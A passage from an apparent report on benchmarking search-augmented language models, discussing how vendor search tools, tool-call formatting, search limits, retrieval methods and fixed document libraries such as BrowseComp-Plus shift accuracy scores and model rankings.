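| GPT-5.2 | 74.0% | 90.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.0% | 40.0% |

Zhang, McKeown and Muresan could not control how much the vendors' tools searched, and they can only speculate about why Claude's score halved. The figures describe two products as they were set up at the time and don't measure the models' ability. GPT-5.4 showed a similar dependence on OpenAI's search tool on SealQA, where that tool raised its score far more than outside services did.

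A shared pipeline can also favour some models. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote its search or browsing requests in the wrong format on 44% of the news questions, so its score of 48.0% partly reflects how well the model works with the software. The search limit also affects scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82.0% with up to five searches and 67.0% with up to seven.

The choice of search program can reverse a ranking. With the older word-matching program BM25, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Claude Opus 4 on BrowseComp-Plus by 19.0% to 15.5%. With a newer program that matches meaning, Claude won by 36.1% to 28.7%. A shared test is more convincing if the ranking holds with at least two search programs.

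A fixed library such as BrowseComp-Plus also makes a test repeatable, and researchers can control which pages the library contains. When Chen, Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting pages, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. It answered 35.4% correctly when it had to find the pages with the better search program, so most of its trouble was in finding them.

But they kept only questions for which they could find supporting pages, and the library is tiny compared with the web. Adding about 9.7 million other documents lowered the accuracy of the open model Qwen3-32B from 10.4% to 7.1%. A search gain measured in a small library that is sure to contain the answer will probably overstate the gain for local facts that may have only one page on the web, or none. Live search is a more realistic test for those facts, but its results change from week to week, so researchers should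 run all the models they want to compare at about the same time.
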